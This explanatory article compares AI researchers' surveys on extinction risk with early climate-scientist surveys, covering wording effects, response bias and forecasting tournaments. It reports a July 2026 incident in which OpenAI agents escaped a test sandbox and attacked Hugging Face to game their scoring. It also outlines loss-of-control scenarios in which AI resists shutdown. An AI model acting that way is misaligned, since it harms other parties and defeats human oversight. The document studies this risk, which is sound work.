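# AI researchers' divided views on extinction risk, compared with early surveys of climate scientists

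## The two groups of surveys and the question they raise

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether AI could end human life or human control over the future. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (an extinction-level outcome, for short), but individual answers varied widely. The next round of the survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had a median of 10%, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

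Climate scientists were once divided over whether climate change was mostly the result of human activity. In a 1996 questionnaire, about 40% of respondents agreed that it was and about 44% disagreed. *The Perspectives of Climate Scientists on Global Climate Change* (Bray and von Storch, 2007) reports the full results. Few climate scientists would disagree today. Whether this shift is a good precedent for AI depends on what questions the surveys asked and who was surveyed.

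### Two readings of a divided field

The division can be read as evidence against the danger. AI researchers know these systems better than almost anyone, so if the warnings rested on strong evidence, the argument goes, they would have moved towards a high number. Yet in 2023 at least half of them answered 5% or less. Grace and colleagues conclude more cautiously from the variety of answers that "there isn't strong evidence understood by all experts" that such an outcome is either certain or implausible. If the division shows that the case for danger is unproven, it also shows that the case for safety is unproven.

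This reasoning was used earlier in the climate debate. In *Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, Bast and Taylor (2007) counted how many scientists agreed and disagreed with each statement in Bray and von Storch's 2003 repeat survey. The booklet was published by the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that campaigned against climate regulation. They concluded that scientists did not think the debate was over, and that it was therefore not the right time for politicians to start making plans.

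The rival reading is that experts normally disagree about a hazard when its science is young. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the extinction risk from AI, argues that experts in a mature technical field do not usually disagree about whether their machines might kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work behind modern AI, yet Hinton and Bengio warn of disaster while LeCun dismisses the danger. On this view, the split suggests that nobody yet understands the machines well enough to settle the matter.

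If Anyone Builds It concedes that immaturity is a sign of safety in most technologies. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building an atomic bomb. The book argues that AI is an exception because companies "grow" their systems and can make them more powerful without understanding how they work inside. The second reading depends on that exception. Anyone who doubts that engineers could build something so dangerous without understanding it will find the field's immaturity reassuring.

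The readings also overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. The case for danger may be weak today because the science is young and few people have yet done the work that would strengthen or refute it.

### What the experts disagree about

People who fear an extinction-level outcome mostly describe an unintended loss of control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In their account, companies and governments hand AI systems more work and more decisions, and the systems pursue goals that people have stated imperfectly. Grace and colleagues presented their respondents with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since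 both help with almost any goal. If it could also break into computer networks or design a virus, people might be unable to take back control.

An incident in July 2026 partly illustrates this worry. AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report. The agents pursued their goal in a way nobody had authorised, which is the early part of the feared scenario. The attack is much weaker evidence for the later part, in which such agents keep control while people try to take it back.

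Doubters dispute different steps in the argument for extinction risk. Many see AI as a tool that will stay under its makers' control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes one camp of experts who hold this view and give low probabilities, and another who regard AI as an uncontrollable agent and give high ones. Some also doubt that AI systems will seek power. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Another objection concerns how fast AI will improve. Some AI systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cautions that such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration.

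The argument depends on several steps all happening, so modest disagreements about each step can produce large disagreements about the conclusion. With four steps, someone who gives each a 90% chance, provided the earlier ones have happened, arrives at 66%, while someone who gives each 30% arrives at less than 1%. The best-known specialists disagree even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero.

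Around 1990, climate scientists disagreed about whether warming had begun, how much of any warming was natural, and how far and how fast it would go. They seldom argued about human extinction. Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat in the atmosphere. By the end of the 1970s, scientific opinion had settled on warming as the most likely prospect, and scientists expected it to become evident around 2000, according to the American Institute of Physics' history *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026). Bast and Taylor recall that satellite and weather-balloon readings showing little or no warming kept scientists disputing whether it had begun through the 1980s and 1990s.

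They also disagreed about the harm. In 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency said the coming rise in temperature could be catastrophic. Days later the National Academy of Sciences issued a reassuring report, which the *New York Times* science writer Walter Sullivan summed up as "the greenhouse effect is for real but we can live with it". Both bodies expected the planet to warm, but it was hard to say how much, partly because of the computer models. As late as 1996, Bray and von Storch's respondents rated the models' handling of clouds at 3.06 on a scale from 1 (very inadequate) to 7 (very adequate), and their handling of radiation at 4.63.

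### Four types of question

These disputes call for different survey questions. An existence question asks whether an effect is real or already happening, as in the 1996 questionnaire's item "We can say for certain that global warming is a process already underway". An attribution question asks whether human activity is the main cause of an observed change. A magnitude question asks how large or how fast an effect will be, such as how many degrees of warming to expect or how many years until machines outperform people at every task. A catastrophe question asks for the chance of an extreme, possibly irreversible outcome, such as the extinction question that Grace and colleagues put to AI authors.

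Mixing these types of question spoils a comparison, because the same people answer them differently. In 1996 about six in ten respondents agreed that warming was certainly under way, while only four in ten agreed that climate change was mostly human in origin. A writer could use the same survey to show consensus by quoting the first question, or division by quoting the second. A later survey in the series, *CliSci2008 A Survey of the Perspectives of Climate Scientists* (2008), placed the two questions one after the other, so readers could easily see how much more widely respondents accepted warming than its human cause.

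The 5% figure from 2023 and the near-even split from 1996 therefore cannot be compared directly. AI authors answered a question about catastrophe, while climate scientists answered one about whether people were causing climate change. The question of human cause hardly arises for AI, since nobody doubts that people build AI systems. The answers also differ in form. AI authors gave probabilities, whereas climate scientists marked their agreement on a seven-point scale, and no formula turns a 3 on that scale into a percentage.

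Two survey questions about catastrophe can also refer to very different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts judged that, if current practice continued, 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. "Catastrophic" there meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That is far short of extinction, so a headline that set this 10% beside the AI authors' 5% would be comparing two different events.

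### Spread and individual uncertainty

Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%. The median is the middle answer, 5%, and the mean is the sum divided by five, 16%. One expert accounts for most of the gap. If the 60% became 90%, the mean would rise to 22% and the median would stay the same. Answers to the 2023 AI survey were similarly skewed, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean on its own makes the typical respondent sound too worried, but quoting only the median hides a worried minority.

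Spread is how far apart the experts' answers to the same question are. In the example, the lowest and highest answers are 59 percentage points apart. Survey researchers often prefer the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers, because a single extreme answer cannot widen it. Here the middle half runs from 2% to 12%, a range of 10 points.

Individual uncertainty is how unsure one expert is, which is different from the spread of answers across the group. If all five had answered 50%, the spread would be zero, although each of them would be as unsure as anyone can be about a yes-or-no event. If three were certain the disaster would not happen and two were certain that it would, the spread would be as large as possible, although nobody in the group would feel any doubt. "Experts are uncertain" could describe either group, but it would mean that each expert is unsure in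 the first case and that the experts disagree in the second.

Both readings of the AI surveys start from the spread of answers among researchers, but individual researchers are also uncertain. When Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Much of the field is therefore unsure, and only part of the division is between convinced optimists and convinced pessimists.

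### Who answers, and what the answers can prove

Every survey has a sampling frame, the list or group from which researchers draw the people they contact. Grace and colleagues' frame was authors who had published at the six venues in 2022. Another group can give a very different answer to nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event at Harvard University, the median audience member put the chance of an extinction-level outcome between 40% and 60%. The slightly different wording and advances in AI may explain some of the difference, but so may the fact that the audience had chosen to attend. Climate survey results also vary with the frame. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, cites a 2009 survey in which 82% of earth scientists in general, but 97% of actively publishing climatologists,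 called human activity a significant contributor to climate change.

The response rate, the share of people contacted who answer, was 15% for the 2023 AI survey and about 40% for the 1996 climate survey. A low rate leaves room for non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from those who don't. Worried researchers might be more willing to answer a survey about AI's dangers, so Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague about the subject. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may instead over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This offers some reassurance, but researchers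 in the same group can hold different opinions, and nobody knows what the 85% who didn't answer think.

For some surveys, nobody can calculate a response rate. Bray and von Storch ran their 2003 survey online and announced it, with a shared password, through a professional bulletin and several mailing lists. According to RealClimate (2008), a blog by climate scientists, the password for one of their surveys then appeared on a mailing list of climate sceptics. Critics identified that survey as the 2003 one, which Bast and Taylor based their booklet on.

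Even a perfect sample would show only what experts believed. Grace and colleagues warn against treating AI researchers' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth, since their respondents have no special skill at forecasting and small changes in wording changed some answers considerably. Bray and von Storch objected to partisan use of their results, writing on the blog Klimazwiebel (2014) that they had no wish to provide "fodder for this camp or that camp". An advantage of their early surveys is that, after three decades of further measurement and research, anyone can look up which respondents in 1996 were right about the cause of warming, while nobody can yet check the AI researchers' answers about extinction.

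## Large surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The medians of 5% and 10% both come from this series. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest round.

The procedure has stayed much the same. Grace's team lists the researchers who published at leading AI venues in the previous year and writes to everyone whose address it can find, offering payment and sending reminders. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Since 2023 the team has also invited authors from three other conferences and a journal.

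Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions, which keeps the questionnaire short and lets the team try different wordings on comparable groups. Only about a quarter of the 2023 respondents answered a question about extinction within the next hundred years, because the others received one of two closely related questions instead. This has caused confusion, since it can look as if most people skipped the question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, at least 95% of respondents answered some version of each type of question that mentioned extinction.

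In the main version of the question, respondents estimate the probability that "future AI advances" will cause an extinction-level outcome, with no deadline. That outcome includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, so an answer of 10% doesn't show how much of the probability is for extinction and how much is for disempowerment.

### The survey of December 2024

Portfolio reports that for the fourth round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. The results came out 21 months after the fieldwork, so they describe opinion well before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The extinction figures here come from press and newsletter accounts, which agree with one another, not from a paper by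 AI Impacts.

For the main wording of the question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled its three extinction questions, which 1,489 people answered, the mean was 18.2%. About 51% of those respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25% in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, so a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or lower and another quarter put it at 25% or higher, some at 100%.

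These figures also put bounds on the average answer of the most worried quarter. If the quartiles describe the same pooled answers, people who answered below 25% account for at least 2.5 and at most about 9 points of the 18.2-point mean. The top 26% must supply the rest, so their own average must lie between 36% and 60%. The high mean therefore reflects a sizeable group who think the odds of disaster are somewhere near even, rather than a handful of people who wrote 100%.

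Hanania's conclusion that "the field can't agree on anything" is close to true of the size of the risk, where the upper quartile of estimates is 25 times the lower. But researchers agree far more about some practical questions than about the probability, and estimates of 10% and 25% may call for much the same precautions.

Portfolio adds a warning from AI Impacts that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the companies that build the most capable systems, because those companies have been publishing less at the venues from which it draws its names. This matters more with each round. Authors at NeurIPS and ICML were a reasonable stand-in for the people at the forefront of AI in 2016, but by 2024 much of the leading work was done inside companies that no longer described it in papers.

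### Four wordings of the question

The 2023 survey is the best place to see how much wording matters, because it was large and Grace and colleagues published the results for each version. Every respondent got a general question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume such machines would exist one day and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three direct questions about an extinction-level outcome.

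| Outcome in the 2023 question | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has an extremely bad long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause an extinction-level outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes an extinction-level outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause an extinction-level outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

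The median answer to the loss-of-control question was twice as high as the medians for the other questions, but the difference in opinion is small. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, and many chose 5% or 10%. On the main wording, the median was 5%, but 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. If another 3% of respondents had raised their answer to 10%, the median would have doubled. On the loss-of-control wording, 51% gave at least 10%, just enough to make the median 10%.

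Random groups of these sizes would differ by four points about one time in ten by chance alone. The higher median is therefore weak evidence that researchers fear loss of control more than they fear AI in general. That view would also be inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI might cause an extinction-level outcome. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, but the difference is too small to establish that.

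The hundred-year deadline had a clearer effect. It lowered the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more by six percentage points, a drop that would seldom occur by chance. Logic also requires any effect to be in this direction, since a deadline excludes later disasters. AI Impacts uses the same logic to defend the 5% figure, because anyone who gives a 5% chance of extinction within a century must give at least 5% with no time limit.

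The means differ more, at 16.2% on the main wording and 9% for an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts assigned the direct questions at random, so a difference between groups of people can't explain this. Extinction is one kind of extremely bad outcome, so it shouldn't be rated likelier than the whole category. A few respondents might argue that weaker AI could also cause extinction, or that a permanent loss of human power need not be terrible. For most, the form of the question is the likelier explanation. Someone filling in a single box can write 60% without saying how probable the good outcomes are, whereas someone dividing up 100% has to take those 60 points from other outcomes. Anyone who quotes 16% as the average researcher's estimate should also quote the 9%.

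### Change since 2016

The first survey had 352 respondents. It contained the general question about long-run impact, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers as 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. (They add up to 80% because each figure is the middle answer for its own category.)

The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was still 5% in 2022 and 2023. In a separate 2019 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, NeurIPS and ICML authors answered the same question with a median of 2%. The clearer change was a drop in optimism, as the median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023.

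The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, 17% of those invited. Their mean probability for an extremely bad outcome was 14%, and 48% of them gave it at least 10%. In the 2023 survey, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and public warnings about extinction followed. Researchers also moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047. Worry about an extremely bad outcome, as measured by this question, fell despite the publicity, which suggests that the surveys don't merely measure publicity.

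Part of the fall may be due to differences in method. Only 73% of the 2022 respondents finished the questionnaire, compared with 95% in 2023, and those who finished in 2022 may have been more interested than those who dropped out. The four extra venues are a less likely cause, because the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held much the same opinions as the full sample.

The direct questions have a shorter history, and their 2022 results are imprecise because only 149 people answered the main wording and 162 the loss-of-control wording. The median on the main wording then rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Because of the same clustering of answers, a small shift was enough to double it. Across the three direct questions combined, the share of answers at 10% or more rose from about 46.5% to 51%, and the mean on the main wording rose by only about two points.

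With samples this large, the increase is probably not due to chance. It is harder to tell whether researchers changed their minds or different researchers replied, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the two surveys. Over the whole period, the surveys found an unchanged median on the general question up to 2023, then a modest rise in worry on the direct question.

### Hope and fear in the same people

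AI Impacts concluded from the 2023 answers to the general question that there are "few confident optimists or pessimists about advanced AI". About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

Of the 68% of respondents who expected AI to turn out well, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. These optimists made up about 33% of the whole sample. In total, 58% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance, so more than half of the people who saw a substantial risk of something like extinction also expected AI to turn out well.

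The general question asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes. Since 64% gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, at most 36% can have given zero to the extremely bad one. The true share is lower if any of that 36% ruled out only the extremely good outcome.

Researchers who see a real chance of extinction don't necessarily worry about it most. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, 83% thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Fewer thought so of a powerful AI having badly set goals (46%) or causing a catastrophe (43%). Grace and colleagues point out that the question doesn't separate how likely a scenario is from how bad it would be. Near-certain but limited harm from deepfakes may therefore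 rank above a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues found an even lower ranking in a 2025 survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern, Portfolio reports. This is compatible with the 10% median, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation as their main concern.

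In 2023, 55% of respondents also said that concerns about future AI risks were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. This seems at odds with their own probability estimates. They may have been thinking of public fears about present-day chatbots, or they may have thought that others worried for the wrong reasons. Respondents weren't told whose concerns the question was about.

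### Support for safety research

Researchers agree more about what to do than about how likely disaster is. In 2016, just under half said that society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did at the time. The share rose to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. A separate survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also found 68%, so most of the increase probably happened before ChatGPT.

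The seven in ten researchers who expressed this support don't necessarily fear extinction. AI Impacts defines safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the potential risks of AI systems rather than improving what they can do. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* used an even more appealing description, which included making systems "more robust, more trustworthy". Someone who only wants hiring tools to be less biased could easily support research under either description. A researcher might also support more spending on an unlikely danger because it receives so little now.

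Respondents also rated a narrower problem, the one Russell describes in his argument about badly specified goals. In 2023, 54% called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally didn't consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many seem to regard it as important but not yet urgent, or as too hard to make progress on now. All three ratings had risen since 2016.

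Researchers agree less about whether to slow down. AI Impacts asked which pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024. Opinion may have moved since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But the two surveys asked different questions, and someone who wants to slow the leading companies may still welcome faster progress elsewhere.

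### Objections to the framing

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that many of them are written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* places the survey in the context of effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. Critics of the movement say speculation about this threat distracts from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and violations of privacy. Grace and colleagues received their funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both have ties to the movement.

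The questionnaire's wording lends this objection some support. Respondents to the general question must assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which some researchers doubt. The question's example of an extremely bad outcome is human extinction, though it could have been a world war or a permanent dictatorship. Someone who had never thought of AI as an extinction risk might give extinction a few per cent simply because it was listed.

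AI Impacts replies that the survey is less focused on extinction than critics think. Half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. The direct extinction question came near the end. If the subject had annoyed many people, they would have stopped, but 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page. The medians would still have been 5% even if the 5% who left had all been the least worried and another 5%, equally unworried, had skipped the direct question.

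That reply deals with annoyance, but people can finish a slanted questionnaire without complaint. Comparing the answers is more informative. The question that assumes superhuman machines produced a mean of 9%, lower than the 16.2% on a direct question without that assumption, which suggests that the assumption did not inflate the results. It is harder to rule out that merely mentioning extinction raises the numbers, since all four questions mention it. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so critics could check whether people who first read about everyday risks gave lower probabilities.

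Another difficulty is that people are bad at expressing small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of the odds of rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less easily swayed. Grace and colleagues also note that survey respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, although one would expect practice with rare events to lower them. This only partly defends the survey's results, because people who already believe that AI is dangerous have more reason to think about it.

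Similar answers to the three direct questions don't settle the matter either, because the questions share most of their wording and none gives examples of low odds. A stronger test would give one group of researchers the current question and another group the same question alongside the odds of an unlikely event, such as a large asteroid strike.

Similar questions elsewhere in the survey have produced very different answers. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asks others the same about every occupation. The years below are when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

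| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why forecasts for the two differ so much. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations follows questions about specific workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, and thinking of a surgeon may make full automation seem more distant. Some test respondents also seemed to consider when employers would adopt the machines, although the wording refers only to when they would be feasible.

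A smaller change in the question's wording also had a large effect on forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence reached 50% after 17 years when respondents gave a year for a set probability, and after 34 years when they gave a probability for a set year.

If researchers' forecasts about their own technology can shift by decades with the wording of a question, their extinction probabilities deserve no more trust than those forecasts. The automation questions are about machines that respondents help to build, while the extinction question also requires judgements about politics, warfare and human survival, on which AI researchers have no special training. The figures are evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but a different wording could well have given a median of 2% or 15%.

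### Researchers who did not answer

A commenter under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected non-response bias, with unconcerned researchers never opening the questionnaire. Because only 15% responded, the true share of researchers who put extinction risk at 10% or more could be anywhere from 7%, if no non-respondents would have done so, to 92%, if all of them would have.

Neither extreme is believable. AI Impacts kept its invitations vague, and it looked up demographic details of many people who hadn't replied in 2023 so that it could compare response rates across groups. It also argues that its 15% response rate is ordinary. One analysis of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but would have predicted about 10% for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a 4% response rate.

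An ordinary response rate can still produce a biased sample, so it helps to work out how large the bias would need to be. Call a researcher worried if he or she would answer 10% or more on the main question. In 2023, 47% of respondents were worried in this sense. Let *s* be that share, and let *r* be how many times likelier worried researchers were to reply than the rest. The share of worried researchers among everyone invited is then

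*p* = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

With *r* = 3 this gives 0.47 / (0.47 + 3 × 0.53), or about 23%. The result for other values is as follows.

| How much likelier worried researchers were to reply | Share of all invited researchers who would give 10% or more |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 47% |
| 1.5 times | 37% |
| 2 times | 31% |
| 3 times | 23% |
| 5 times | 15% |
| 8 times | 10% |

A threefold difference would cut the share by about half, but nearly a quarter of the field would still see at least a one-in-ten chance of an extinction-level outcome. The same calculation reduces the 2024 survey's 51% to 26%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that such surveys may instead attract optimists. If worried researchers were only a third as likely as others to reply, the true share in 2023 would have been 73%.

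For *r* to equal 3, about 31% of worried researchers would have had to reply and only 10% of the others. That is a big difference for an invitation that didn't reveal its subject. Also, only 10.3% of respondents said that they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. That figure would probably have been higher if concern about AI had strongly influenced who took part.

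The median is much more sensitive to who replied than the share of respondents who gave 10% or more. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. If researchers with this view were 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, they would be a minority of those invited, and the true median would be below 5%. That would take response rates of about 17% for this group and 13% for the rest, a difference that could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of countries, career stages or other demographic groups.

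## Expert panels and studies of why AI specialists disagree

Survey respondents may give the extinction question only a moment's thought, and nobody challenges their answers. Several research teams have instead asked smaller groups to debate the question for weeks or months, or to explain the reasons for their opinions. These studies are too small, and their participants too unusual, to show how opinion divides across the field. They are better evidence of why specialists disagree and whether more information would bring their views closer.

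### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict distant events, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on political and economic questions with short deadlines. The others were experts on threats to humanity, including about 30 on AI. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. The institute offered money for accuracy and for persuading others.

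Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts.

| Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

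In the tournament, the AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The experts' estimate of 3% is not far from the 5% median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, although the survey question set no deadline and also counted futures in which people survive but lose control.

That narrow definition matters because several of the sceptics' arguments were about how hard it would be to kill everyone. They pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. Others expected people to defend themselves, or an AI to look for resources in space. The worried side replied that an AI might strike first to avoid being switched off, that it could use engineered diseases or weapons nobody has yet invented, and that it might need to succeed only once. A forecaster could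 accept that AI will probably take control of the world and still put extinction below 1%, because they expect some people to survive in remote places.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, despite financial incentives and four months of discussion, neither side materially moved the other. Some participants blamed the format. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies to his forecasts and struggling with teammates' hastily written notes. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Limited discussion may therefore partly explain why few participants changed their minds.

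About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report that a commenter quotes. Those figures cover experts on every threat, so the share among the AI experts could be higher or lower. Either way, the gap in the table is partly a gap between people from different social circles.

It is hard to say which group deserves more trust, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which gives participants points for accurately predicting each other's forecasts. In both groups, the participants who scored best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The top fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24%, but included only five people. The superforecasters' higher scores came from predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar suggests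 that they may simply know each other well.

The shorter-range questions offer a more direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results for three standard tests of language models. The experts had put the probability of the scores that models later achieved at 21%, 25% and 44%, while the superforecasters had put it at 9%, 7% and 20%.

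This weakens the case for preferring superforecasters on AI, but it does little to confirm the experts' 3% estimate, because someone who correctly predicts how soon a model will pass a mathematics test can still be wrong about whether its successors will kill anyone.

The two groups agreed more about what to do than about the odds of extinction. When Hadshar's co-authors at the institute asked where an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks should go, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction was well under 1%.

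### The search for questions that would settle it

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The concerned group had 11 members, all subject experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended them. Over eight weeks the participants read background material and debated in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

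During the debate, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't credit the debate for their changes. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

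Evidence could still matter to both sides, because a small average change is compatible with a large reaction to a particular finding. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% gives such a finding a 5% chance and would raise her estimate to 1% if it came. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to about 0.07% if it doesn't come, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 0.12%. Her average change is small because she thinks the finding is unlikely, even though she would react strongly to it. The sceptics told the institute that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theoretical arguments. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a demonstration of roughly this kind, though escaping from a test falls short of copying oneself and resisting shutdown.

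The groups agreed about a good deal. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

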